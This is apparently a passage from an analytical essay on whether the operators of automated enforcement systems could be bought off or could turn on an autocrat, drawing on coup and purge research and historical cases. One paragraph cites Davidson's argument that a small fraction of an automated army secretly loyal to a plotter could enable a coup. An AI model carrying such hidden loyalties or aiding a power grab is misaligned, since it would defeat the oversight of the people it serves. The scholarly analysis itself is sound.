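A signal like this spares operators the danger of asking around, because nobody has to approach a colleague who might report them. It may not have to change their beliefs much, either. If a protest makes each colleague's chance of joining seem to rise from 30 to 41 percent, a plot that needs 10 of 30 operators goes from a roughly even chance of success to a 90 percent chance.

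*Autocrats, Winning Coalitions, and Mass Revolts* (Apolte 2016) gives a different reason why protest matters. The loyalty norm of selectorate theory can bind supporters even to a ruler they know to be bad. During a mass revolt, they can improve their chances of belonging to the next government by siding with the crowd, for example by refusing to use violence. In the model, Apolte assumes that supporters who do so are certain to keep their places. Protest thus raises the gain b, whereas in Casper and Tyson's account it mainly raises the expected chance of success.

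The evidence that protests precede coups fits both explanations. Baker and colleagues found that more protest in one year was associated with a higher estimated gain from a coup the next year. Peace Science Digest reports that protests near the capital are especially useful for predicting coup attempts. But an economic crisis could cause both the protests and the coup, so these findings do not prove that insiders were responding to the crowd.

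If a ruler silences the public, insiders lose both the shared signal and the safer way out. It also becomes impossible to tell what people think from quiet streets, which suggest that people are fairly content only where they are free to protest.

Automated enforcement could make this silence easier to achieve. In Apolte's model, people protest to express themselves, and find it more satisfying when others protest too. A protest grows only if the share of people taking part exceeds x/(2a − x), where x is the penalty that the security forces impose on each protester and a measures public discontent. If a = 1 and x = 0.5, more than a third of the public must already be protesting before others join in. If x rises to 0.9, the threshold is 82 percent, and if x reaches 1, protest can never spread.

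Security forces can also let x fall by holding back. In 1989, East German forces did not carry out their leader's order to shoot at demonstrators. Operators could hold back less visibly, by leaving a failed camera unrepaired or being slow to send out drones, so a ruler who uses machines to silence the public still depends on the people who operate them.

The operators of a surveillance system may also know about public anger that never reaches the streets, because they can see what people write in private and how many people the system flags. If each operator sees only a small part of the data, none can be sure what the others have concluded. But if a screen in the control room shows the totals to everyone on duty, each operator can tell that the others have seen them too, as they could with a crowd outside the palace. The ruler could restrict the totals to a few people, but the rest of the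 staff would then find it harder to notice spreading unrest.

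## Why operators may not trust the ruler's payments

A ruler may offer operators a bonus for staying at their posts during an uprising, to be paid once it is over. Suppose the ruler promises $1 million to each of 30 operators. Once the uprising has failed, the ruler already has what the $30 million was meant to buy, and would do better to pay half, or to dismiss the operators and pay nothing. Operators who foresee this will discount the offer, and the ruler may then be unable to buy their loyalty even at a price both sides would have accepted. This is a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it.

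An employee can sue a company that withholds a bonus, but a ruler usually controls the judges, so operators can't rely on the courts to make him pay. His main reason to pay is that he will need their loyalty again. Whether that is enough depends on how soon he will need it and what the operators can do to him in the meantime.

### A leader whose supporters can remove him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models this problem with a ruler who collects an island's revenue until a challenger defeats him in battle. The ruler needs captains to win battles but can govern without them between battles, so he is tempted to stop paying them as soon as a battle ends.

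In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5 in effort and risk. If both sides have 30 captains, each side wins half the time, and a captain needs an income of 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler therefore pays out 75 a year and keeps 15. Keeping his word is worth 100 to him in total, allowing for the battles he may lose. If he instead keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, and then loses because nobody will fight for him, he gets 360. Fear of lacking support at the next challenge is therefore far too weak to make him pay, and captains who work this out will not fight for him.

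The captains can trust the ruler only if they would remove him as soon as he cheated. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he prefers the 100. Myerson's captains meet at a court, where they learn how the ruler has treated each of them. The more severely they can punish a ruler who cheats, the stronger the rivals he can raise an army against.

| If the ruler cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
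|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts him | 12 captains |
| All desert him when the next challenger arrives | 16 captains |
| All remove him at once | 38 captains |

False complaints are not much of a problem in this model, because a captain who still receives his income would lose it by bringing the ruler down. A captain whom the ruler has cheated has no income left to protect, so the others have reason to believe him. Even a captain's unexplained absence from court can warn them.

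Rarer challenges also reduce how much a ruler can credibly promise. Suppose again that the two sides are evenly matched, and that the captains can punish the ruler only by deserting him at the next challenge. By Myerson's formula, he can credibly promise them at most 40 percent of his revenue if challengers come every five years on average, and 14 percent if they come every 50 years. So if automated enforcement makes revolts rare, it also makes a ruler's promises harder to believe, unless the operators have a quicker way to punish him.

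### What this does to the two claims about small groups

Operators often do have a quicker way, because the ruler needs them every day and not only in battle. If he cheats all 30 at once, they can all stop work, so he is more likely to cheat them one at a time. An operator who does not receive a promised $1 million can do nothing alone if stopping the system takes ten people. But if the other 29 hear about it and expect the same treatment, ten of them may well stop, and the ruler would then lose more than the $1 million he saved.

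The claims that small groups are cheap to buy and that they organize easily are therefore not simply opposed, because some ability to organize makes the ruler's payments believable. A ruler who keeps the teams apart and scans their messages makes plots harder, but he also makes his offers less believable, because it is harder for anyone to find out whom he has cheated.

The ruler could instead pay in advance. Myerson shows that a leader whose captains never talk to one another can still win over a new captain with a large enough advance, which in the example comes to five years' income. But then the ruler has to trust the operator, who already has the money and may not do what the ruler paid for.

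Operators who can punish a broken promise can also demand more than the ruler promised. The 30 captains need 2.5 each, but they would get 3 if they shared the whole revenue equally. The model does not rule out such a demand. Myerson thinks the outcome depends on what the captains have come to expect of one another. The ruler wants operators to be able to defend an agreed wage but not renegotiate it, and it is hard to see how he could let them discuss one without the other.

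Myerson's argument also complicates the advice to train plenty of replacements. In selectorate theory, a large pool of replacements lets a ruler pay less for loyalty, because supporters who might defect fear losing their place under a new ruler. But according to Myerson, a leader who can always recruit freely has no reason to pay people for past service, so courtiers need some control over whom he hires. The two arguments are compatible only if everyone knows that the ruler will keep the people he already has. In the 2002 selectorate model, he keeps them because he personally likes them. Without that attachment, a large pool makes even loyal people's posts insecure.

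Rulers have sometimes given their guards more than a promise of payment. The American Prospect (2012) compares the gifts of money that Roman emperors made to the praetorian guard with the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies run. A business is probably the safer reward for an army, because the army can resist losing a business it runs. Meng argues more generally in *Accessing the State* that institutions bind a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. For operators, the equivalent might be a veto over dismissals or control of the account they are paid from. Either would make the ruler's promises more believable but would also make him less safe.

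### Rulers who kept their supporters divided

Stalin and Saddam Hussein don't fit Myerson's argument well. Both ruled for decades, and Goldring and Matthews, in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, name both as frequent purgers of their own elites. According to Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016), Saddam would announce the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty and have them executed in front of their colleagues. He gave the posts of eliminated rivals to relatives and members of his clan, according to Sudduth's earlier dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013, under the name Koga). His officers could hardly have trusted his promises, yet he stayed in power until a foreign invasion removed him.

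Myerson accepts that an established tyrant, such as Stalin or Ivan the Terrible, can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him. But a man who does not yet have power cannot use fear to recruit his first followers. The first followers of such tyrants must have misjudged them, so Myerson regards these tyrannies as exceptions. The secure privileges that Soviet officials obtained after Stalin's death fit Myerson's model better.

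This defence works for leaders who are still seeking power, but it is much weaker for those who already have it. A ruler who automates enforcement will probably be in power already, with a police force that can frighten the engineers.

Followers also seem to misjudge their leaders fairly often. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, collected data on 572 members of the top ruling bodies of 16 autocracies between 1922 and 2020. Dictators purged 32 percent of the original members but only 11 percent of those who joined later. The original members had usually seized power together and knew whom they could trust, so by Myerson's reasoning they should have been the best protected. Goldring and Matthews think dictators feared them most for the same reason.

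Their colleagues often had little reason to defend them. When a dictator removes one member of the elite, the others can compete for the vacant post and its income. Some evidently see this as an opportunity, whereas Myerson's mechanism needs each courtier to take the mistreatment of another as a warning. The numbers are not conclusive, because Goldring and Matthews did not pick the 16 regimes at random and some victims may really have been plotting. In addition, two thirds of the founders escaped a purge.

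Sometimes insiders do take a ruler's treatment of others as a warning. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema reportedly had 10 of the 12 ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next and overthrew him in 1979.

Even when division works, it may harm the ruler in other ways. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a ruler who depends on a subordinate to tell her whether she is in danger. A competent subordinate can tell when she is vulnerable, and so when betraying her would succeed, while a less competent one is never sure and stays loyal. Frightened rulers therefore choose less competent subordinates and make worse decisions as a result. The same trade-off probably applies to operators, since an engineer who does not understand the system well enough to sabotage it at the right moment may not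 be able to repair it either.

Fear is also a better substitute for pay in some jobs than in others. A ruler can see whether an operator has approved a command, but not easily whether an engineer searching for a fault is trying hard. Myerson argues similarly that captains have to take the initiative in a chaotic battle and will do so only if they have a real stake in the regime.

### What expected replacement adds to the price

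An operator may trust the ruler to pay this year's salary and still doubt that the job will last. Suppose the ruler pays 1 each year, and the operator values next year's money at d = 0.9 of this year's. A safe post is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If there is a chance q of dismissal each year, with nothing afterwards, the next payment is worth only d(1 − q), and the post is worth

1/(1 − d(1 − q)).

If an operator values next year's pay at 90 percent of this year's, a safe post paying 1 a year is worth 10 to him. With a 20 percent chance of dismissal each year, the same post is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. A rival offering a single payment worth 5 could therefore win over an operator in the insecure post but not one in the safe post. To make the insecure post worth 10 as well, the ruler must pay 2.8 a year.

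| Chance of dismissal each year | Value of a post that pays 1 | Pay needed to make it worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 |

In the earlier example of 30 operators drawn from a pool of 3,000, a 20 percent risk raises what the ruler must pay for loyalty from $1.0 billion to $2.8 billion, if the risk would be the same under a rival.

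Progress in automation could create this insecurity, particularly if operators come to expect, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do, that AI will eventually be able to replace even a ruler's closest allies. If the operators know when they will be replaced, they become more expensive as the date approaches, because they have fewer future payments to lose. Five remaining payments of 1 are worth 4.1, while two are worth only 1.9. The ruler could promise a pension, but nobody could make him pay it once the machines run without the operators.

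### Armed guards who may soon be unnecessary

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models the same difficulty in armies. A rich elite builds an army to repress the rest of the population, but the army can then seize power for itself. The elite can pay soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive, pay them less and risk a coup, or have no army and accept democracy.

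Suppose, to use invented figures, that each soldier would get 10 a year if the army ruled and that an ordinary citizen gets 1 a year under democracy. A coup succeeds with probability 0.1, a failed coup turns the soldiers into ordinary citizens, and next year's money is again worth 0.9 of this year's. The model then gives a wage of about 1.7 a year, which is enough to deter a coup as long as the elite still needs the army and therefore keeps paying it.

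A new democracy that inherits the same army has to pay each soldier 8.1 at once to prevent a coup. It has no use for soldiers whose job was repression and will disband them as soon as it can, so they don't trust its promises of later pay. If the chance of a successful coup is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the elite must pay 2.5 a year, while the democracy would have to pay 16.2 at once. The treasury can provide at most 10 per soldier, so the army attempts a coup.

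A ruler who is about to automate the last operators' jobs is in the same position as that democracy, because he will soon no longer need the people he has promised to pay. A ruler who will need them for years can spread the payments out. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a foreign threat makes a democracy's promises to its soldiers more believable, because the country will still need an army. Operators who also run the country's air defences might feel secure for the same reason.

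The model treats the army as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the difficulty soldiers have in acting together. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study the earlier decision of how strong an army to build when the government knows that its choice will affect its control of the army later. Rulers make a similar decision when they choose how much of a system to let one team control.

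### Acting early, or earning while it lasts

Operators who expect to lose their power have a reason to use it first. Sudduth's model of purges shows why, although it concerns military and political elites. The elite can attempt a coup now or wait. If it waits, the ruler later gives it just enough to make a coup not worth attempting.

Suppose that seizing power would be worth $1 billion to the operators, and that their chance of success is 30 percent today but will fall to 10 percent after the next upgrade. Acting now is worth $300 million on average. Waiting is worth only $100 million, because the ruler will not need to offer them more than that after the upgrade. He can keep them from acting now only by paying them the other $200 million before the upgrade. Sudduth notes that, in related models, bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is large and rapid.

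Even operators who expect to be replaced may prefer to earn while the job lasts, and each decides separately, whereas Sudduth's elite decides as one. Expecting replacement does reduce what an operator loses if a plot fails, because the post is then worth 3.6 years' pay instead of ten. Suppose a successful plot would bring an operator the equivalent of ten years' pay. If dismissal were the only punishment for failure, the chance of success needed to make joining worthwhile would fall from 50 to 26 percent. If failure also meant a prison sentence that the operator considered as bad as losing 30 years' pay, the required chance would fall only from 80 to 77 percent. Under a ruler who punishes plotters severely, most operators would probably take the money, especially if a few years of it would make them rich.

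The ruler can encourage this by replacing a few people at a time and keeping the timetable secret, so that each operator can hope to be among the last replaced. Operators seem most likely to act early when a single upgrade threatens all of them at once and they all know the date.

### When rulers purge

Sudduth is mainly interested in the opposite case, in which the elite is weak now but expects to recover. If its chance of a successful coup is 10 percent today and would be 30 percent next year, the ruler can dismiss enough people to hold next year's chance down to 10 percent. The elite gains nothing by fighting back at once, because its chance is no better today. If the chance were already 30 percent, the same purge would provoke a coup. So rulers should purge when they are relatively safe, rather than when the danger of a coup is greatest, as many scholars had assumed.

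Sudduth tested this with news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders purged members of the armed or security forces for political reasons in 320 of 3,200 years of rule. Sudduth looked at leaders who had just taken power in a coup to find moments when elites were weak. A successful coup shows that enough armed people support the new leader, which discourages everyone else from attempting another coup for a while.

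Leaders who took power in a coup were less likely than others to fall to a coup in roughly their first two years. They were more likely to purge in roughly their first five years, most of all at the beginning. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged least at the beginning, when they were most at risk. The pattern held when Sudduth excluded purges of people with ties to the previous government, so the new leaders were not just removing old enemies. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took over Sudan in 1969, dismissed three officers from the group that had put him in power. One of them attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry had him executed.

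In a second test, leaders purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when their estimated risk of a coup was low for their country. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Sudduth estimated the risk partly from how each leader had come to power and how long ago, so the two tests overlap. Early purges may also partly explain why the new leaders were safe, although Sudduth's model assumes that a purge takes time to have an effect.

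Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif got the timing wrong in 1999. He dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad but still had the army's support. The army removed Sharif within hours.

Operators may be in most danger just after they have helped the ruler survive a crisis. In the 2013 dissertation, Sudduth argued that failed coups give rulers the same kind of opportunity as successful ones, because they too discourage further attempts. If a plot by a few operators has just collapsed, those who stayed loyal will find it hard to organize for a while. The ruler can then most safely dismiss them as well, or withhold what he promised them for staying out of the plot, provided he can run the system without them.

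## The record of guards, officers and pilots

Emperors, generals and prime ministers have depended on small armed or skilled groups. Historians and political scientists have recorded many cases in which such a group turned on its ruler, but far fewer in which it took the money and stayed loyal. This makes the record harder to interpret than it looks.

### How authoritarian rulers lose power

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish the cause for 303 of them. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions.

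| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed 205 leaders, more than six times as many as popular uprisings did. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, using the word broadly for any forced removal by someone in the inner circle, the government or the security forces. The count includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as seizures of power by soldiers, and it does not separate guards and technicians from ministers and generals.

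Security forces also played a part in some of the other falls. Svolik's example of a popular uprising is Romania in 1989, where Nicolae Ceaușescu fell after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds. The table does not list such refusals as the work of insiders.

Coups have become rarer. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s but four or five a year in the first half of the 2010s. *Coups and regimes* uses a widely cited list by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, which by October 2024 contained 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful. An earlier version listed 475 attempts up to 2017. Unless Powell and Thyne revised the older entries, there were 16 more attempts in the next almost seven years, or between two and three a year.

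The success rate of coups has changed much less than the number of attempts, as Baker and colleagues also observe. Rulers may still have become better at defeating coups. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the success rate is a poor measure of rulers' strength because plotters choose when to act. If they wait until their chances just justify the risk, the success rate measures how much risk they will accept. A stronger ruler then faces fewer attempts, but those that occur succeed about as often as before.

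### Why loyal insiders are missing from the count

The number of coups does not show whether small groups are hard to buy. Suppose 100 rulers each depend on a small guard, and 90 of them pay it enough to stay loyal. Of the other ten, eight are overthrown by their guards and two by crowds. Guards account for 80 percent of the overthrows, even though buying them worked for nine rulers in ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, point out that Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years, even as the economy collapsed. His supporters turned on him only when his health declined and they feared that his wife would succeed him. A list of fallen rulers includes the 2017 coup but omits the decades in which payments kept the army and elite loyal.

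Rulers also stop plots before anyone can count them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think that leaders often, perhaps usually, act before people contemplating a coup or rebellion can attempt one. In their data on more than 160 countries, leaders at high estimated risk of a coup tended to shrink their circle of supporters. These estimated risks predicted changes in political institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did.

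The factors in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical model explain only about 3 percent of the variation in coups within countries over time. They expected a low figure, since a leader can prevent a coup that observers can foresee. The weakness of this argument is that it can also be used to excuse poor predictions, because the figure would be just as low if coups had little to do with the factors they measured.

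Fear, like money, can keep insiders from showing their discontent. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi were what Svolik calls "established autocrats", and none of them fell to insiders. Their inner circles may have been unhappy for decades without it showing in the statistics.

A better test would compare rulers who need few people with rulers who need many, and count the years without coups as well as the coups.

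### Coups and the size of the coalition

Selectorate theory makes a prediction about such a comparison. *Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that extends the theory, concludes that coups are more likely when the winning coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off, which is small or intermediate.

The simplified formula for the price of loyalty shows why there is a worst size. Take the earlier example of a ruler with revenue of $10 billion a year, 3,000 people able to do the work, and supporters who value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. If the ruler needs 30 of them, each gets about $34 million. As the coalition grows, each member's pay falls because more people share the money, and it reaches a low of $1.2 million when the ruler needs 1,667 people. Beyond that point the members become so hard to replace that the ruler has to spend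 much more on them, and pay rises to $3.3 million when he needs all 3,000. In general, pay is lowest when

W/S = 1/(2d),

which is about 0.56 when d is 0.9. Members of a coalition near this size could gain from a change in either direction, so they have the most reason to want a different arrangement.

Evidence from whole countries fits this pattern. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured coalition size on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that the yearly risk of a coup attempt under a healthy leader is roughly ten percentage points higher near the middle of the scale than at the bottom, and that the risk is also low at the top. In the middle of the scale, a leader who will die of a chronic illness within five years faces about six points of additional risk. This makes sense if supporters stay for future payments, which a dying leader cannot make.

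Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built their scale from measures of how independent opposition parties and election authorities are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether a family, army or single party controls the succession. They didn't count supporters, so a dictator with 100,000 police and a dictator with 30 operators could have the same score. The results compare kinds of government, and we can't use them to predict what happens when one kind of government replaces its police with machines. We therefore can't conclude that they favor a ruler with 30 operators and 3,000 candidates, even though the ratio W/S is then 0.01, far from the point at which supporters are worst off.

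Paying insiders more does not always calm them. In *Three Roads to a Coup*, a 2025 conference paper, Smith used corruption to measure what supporters receive. Coups were most likely when mass protest was high and growing, when supporters received too little, and when they received more than expected given economic and political conditions. Smith's explanation for the last result is that leaders overpay supporters shortly before purging some of them, and those who see the purge coming act first. Operators who receive an unexpected bonus might therefore suspect that a purge is coming.

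### Making success look certain

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines why some coups succeed once they have begun. Singh collected 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of them successful, and interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They chose the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers.

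In Singh's view, a coup is therefore mainly a coordination problem. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if enough officers believe them, the coup succeeds. Davidson describes another method that Singh discusses in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others are part of it.

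A minority can defeat a majority that dislikes it if members of the majority do not know how many of their colleagues feel as they do. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army might then be enough to defeat the rest.

Singh found that attempts led by generals succeed more often than those led by lower ranks. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, later sorted 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite, whatever their formal rank. Elite officers include defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta. All other military plotters count as combat officers. The last column of the table applies Capozza's idea to these figures. Assuming that plotters act as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk, it gives the implied ratio of the loss from failure to the gain from success.

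| Plotters | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Implied loss relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% | 3.2 |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% | 0.4 |

Elite officers led 40 percent of the attempts, although any country has only a few of them and thousands of other officers, so each is on average far more dangerous to a ruler. Albrecht and colleagues, like Singh, attribute their success to being better able to coordinate. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, suggests the simpler explanation that senior officers command more troops.

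The last column may also reflect that senior officers have more to lose. A chief of staff already has wealth and status and may wait for a near-certain opportunity, while a captain with a modest salary will accept worse odds. If so, generous pay makes insiders wait for a better chance at a coup but does not rule out an attempt. The calculation is rough, because some plotters act early for fear of arrest and others misjudge their chances.

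A coup can also fail when the high-level officers support it, as the Soviet coup of August 1991 did, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Orbach's summary, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and his allies persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

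Rulers can defeat a coup by showing that they are still in charge. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also describes a 1936 revolt in Tokyo, where junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers and occupied much of the city centre. Some generals seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down.

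Operators of a surveillance system might be better placed than those plotters, because they could block the ruler's messages as well as send their own. They would have to persuade only the people whose cooperation was still needed. Robots would not choose a side based on which one they expected others to join. Davidson argues that a tenth of an automated army would be enough for a coup if it were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

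### The Praetorian Guard in AD 193

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and was by far the strongest force in Rome. It had between 5,000 and 10,000 men, most of them in one fortified camp at the edge of the city. New emperors customarily gave each guardsman a large sum of money. From AD 98 to 180, the Guard overthrew no emperor.

Pertinax became emperor on 1 January 193, the day after conspirators murdered his predecessor, Commodus. He promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces, about three years' pay. The ancient sources disagree about whether he paid all of it or only half. He also tried to restore the discipline that the guardsmen had escaped under Commodus. According to the historian Cassius Dio, a senator in Rome at the time, the Guard's commander then executed a number of soldiers over a failed plot and pretended the emperor had ordered it. The other guardsmen feared they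 would be next.

On 28 March, about 200 guardsmen marched to the palace. Pertinax had other troops there and, Dio thought, could have had the guardsmen killed, but he went out to talk to them. Most were ashamed and put away their swords until one man struck him. Pertinax died after a reign of 87 days.

The Guard then sold the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid from inside the camp, while a rich senator, Didius Julianus, shouted offers from outside the wall. Guardsmen told each man the other's bid. Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces per man, and Julianus won with 25,000, about six years' pay. The total for the whole Guard was between 125 and 250 million sesterces, very roughly an eighth to a third of what modern historians think the empire spent in a year. The Senate confirmed Julianus the same day.

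Three provincial governors with armies refused to accept the result. One of them, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome from the Danube and promised to spare the Guard if it handed over the men who had killed Pertinax. The guardsmen did so and abandoned Julianus. The Senate condemned him to death after he had ruled for 66 days. Severus then summoned the Guard to parade unarmed, surrounded it with his own soldiers, dismissed every man and banned them from coming within a hundred miles of Rome. He replaced them with soldiers from his legions.

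For killing the emperor, the stopping threshold, k, was therefore about 200 out of several thousand guards, or 2 to 4 percent. This was enough only because the rest of the Guard did not protect him. Selling the throne required the support of most of the camp, and keeping the buyer in power required more soldiers than the whole Guard had.

W/S depended on how much time there was to find replacements for the Guard. On the afternoon of the auction, nobody else in Rome could have protected an emperor against the Guard, so W/S was close to 1 and the guardsmen could raise their price by making the bidders compete. Two months later, the empire's roughly 150,000 legionaries could all have replaced the guardsmen, and W/S was between about 0.03 and 0.07. The Guard's fate reflected how replaceable it had become.

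The guardsmen were expensive because they could organize. They lived together, bargained as one body and let two rich men bid against each other, so cheap loyalty and easy organization were hardly separate effects. Operators who control a ruler's machines would also be close at hand and impossible to replace within a day. They would be much fewer and probably unarmed, but they might not face a rival with an army, as the Guard did with Severus. The Guard lost because other armies existed. If a ruler has automated all of his forces and the operators control them, there may be nobody left inside the country who can march on the capital.

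### Israeli reservists in 2023

In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's new government proposed limiting the power of Israel's Supreme Court and giving politicians more control over choosing judges. Hundreds of thousands of people protested over the following months, including many of the air force's reserve pilots, who continue to train and fly missions after their regular service.

According to air force veterans cited in Cyprus Mail's *Israeli air force reservists threaten to stop volunteering over judicial overhaul* (2023), volunteer reservists make up about half the crews on combat missions. JURIST's *Israel dispatch we serve the kingdom not the king say reservists striking* (2023) reports that only around 11 percent of Israel's reservists are volunteers, while the law obliges the rest to serve. A pilot who stopped volunteering therefore risked much less than a soldier who refused an order.

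The pilots could also organize openly. DW's *Israel's military reservists criticize judicial reform* (2023) describes a protest group of about 1,300 former pilots, some of them still in the reserve. In early March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in one fighter squadron announced that they would skip a day of training. The Forward's *Over 100 Israeli air force reservists say will refuse to serve* reports that about 20 representatives of the squadrons and air traffic control staff met the chief of staff and told him that a substantial majority in every squadron would stop flying if the overhaul passed as it stood. Another 250 reservists, from the army's offensive cyber units, said they would stop volunteering.

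On 25 March the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a halt to the legislation because the dispute was endangering the country's security. Netanyahu announced his dismissal the next day. Huge crowds filled the streets that night, and on 27 March a general strike stopped departures from the main airport and closed universities and many public offices. That evening Netanyahu suspended the legislation. He later kept Gallant in office and said he had dropped a plan to let parliament override the court's decisions.

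Talks with the opposition then failed, and the government brought back one part of the overhaul, a bill to stop the courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The reservists' threats grew quickly. AP's *Dozens of Israeli air force vets threaten not to serve* reports a letter from 110 air force veterans, and on 21 July another letter had 1,142 signatures. The signatories included 235 fighter pilots, 98 transport pilots, 89 helicopter pilots and 165 commandos, according to Haaretz figures repeated by Common Dreams. Monash Lens' *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy* puts the total across the armed forces a day later at about 10,000, including some 500 elite intelligence staff. Parliament passed the bill anyway on 24 July, by 64 votes to none, with the opposition boycotting.

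Comparing March with July suggests that the reservists did not win the first concession alone. In July their threat was much larger and weekly protests had gone on for more than 30 weeks, but there was no general strike or open split in the cabinet. The comparison is imperfect because the July bill was narrower, so the government was asking its opponents to accept less. In March everything happened within three days, and nobody can say how much each kind of pressure contributed. The pilots' warnings may have mattered most by persuading Gallant to speak out, since his dismissal for doing so set off the protests and the strike.

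Netanyahu also depended on another small group, the 64 members of his coalition in the 120-seat parliament. Four of them could deprive him of his majority, and some of his coalition partners strongly wanted the overhaul. Although the pilots could weaken the air force, only members of parliament could quickly remove him from office.

The threat was not tested for long, because nearly all the reservists who stopped reporting for duty after the vote returned when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The Supreme Court struck down the July law in January 2024, by eight votes to seven. In March 2025, parliament passed another part of the original plan, which gives politicians more influence over judicial appointments.

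No single value of k describes this case. The regular crews could have flown about half of the missions even if every volunteer reservist had stayed at home, so the reservists could not have grounded the air force. If two thirds of the reservists had stopped flying, about a third of the combat crews would have been missing. A few hundred pilots could therefore do serious damage, and the damage would have grown over the months as those who stayed away lost practice. W/S was close to 1, since training a fighter pilot takes years. The pilots resembled the American air traffic controllers of 1981 in this respect, but the air force had far fewer substitutes ready.

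Operators of automated enforcement would probably be as hard to replace at short notice as the pilots, and the cyber and intelligence reservists did similar work. But the Israelis signed their names to their threat in a democracy, with free newspapers, independent courts and large crowds on their side. Operators under a dictator would have to organize in secret and make the same threat without that support. The pilots' work was also different, because the government did not need fighter jets to control the protesters. Refusing to fly would have weakened the defence of their own families, which is why so many came back in October. An operator who switches off a system of repression has less reason to hesitate, unless the same system guards the border.

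In April 2025, nearly 1,000 current and former members of the air force published another letter, calling for the return of the hostages in Gaza even if that meant ending the war. They did not threaten to stop serving. Most were retired, and probably no more than a tenth were still active in the reserve. The military said it would dismiss the active reservists who had signed, and some signatories withdrew their names after hearing from their commanders. Losing several dozen pilots would not stop the air force from flying, whereas in July 2023 it had faced the possible loss of more than 500.

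## The record of technical staff at AI companies

Employees of AI companies resemble the future operators of automated enforcement more closely than pilots or palace guards do. Their skills are scarce, and governments want to use what they build for war and surveillance. Since 2018, employees have tried several times to make an employer change course. Unlike those operators, though, they mostly build systems rather than run them, so a customer who already has the software may no longer need the people who built it.

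### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. Many Google employees learned of this from the news. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes their letter, which asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed it, and about a dozen resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, but in June they announced they would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. They also published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

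Google lost little money by giving in. The contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, and managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, but Google's revenue in 2018 was more than $130 billion.

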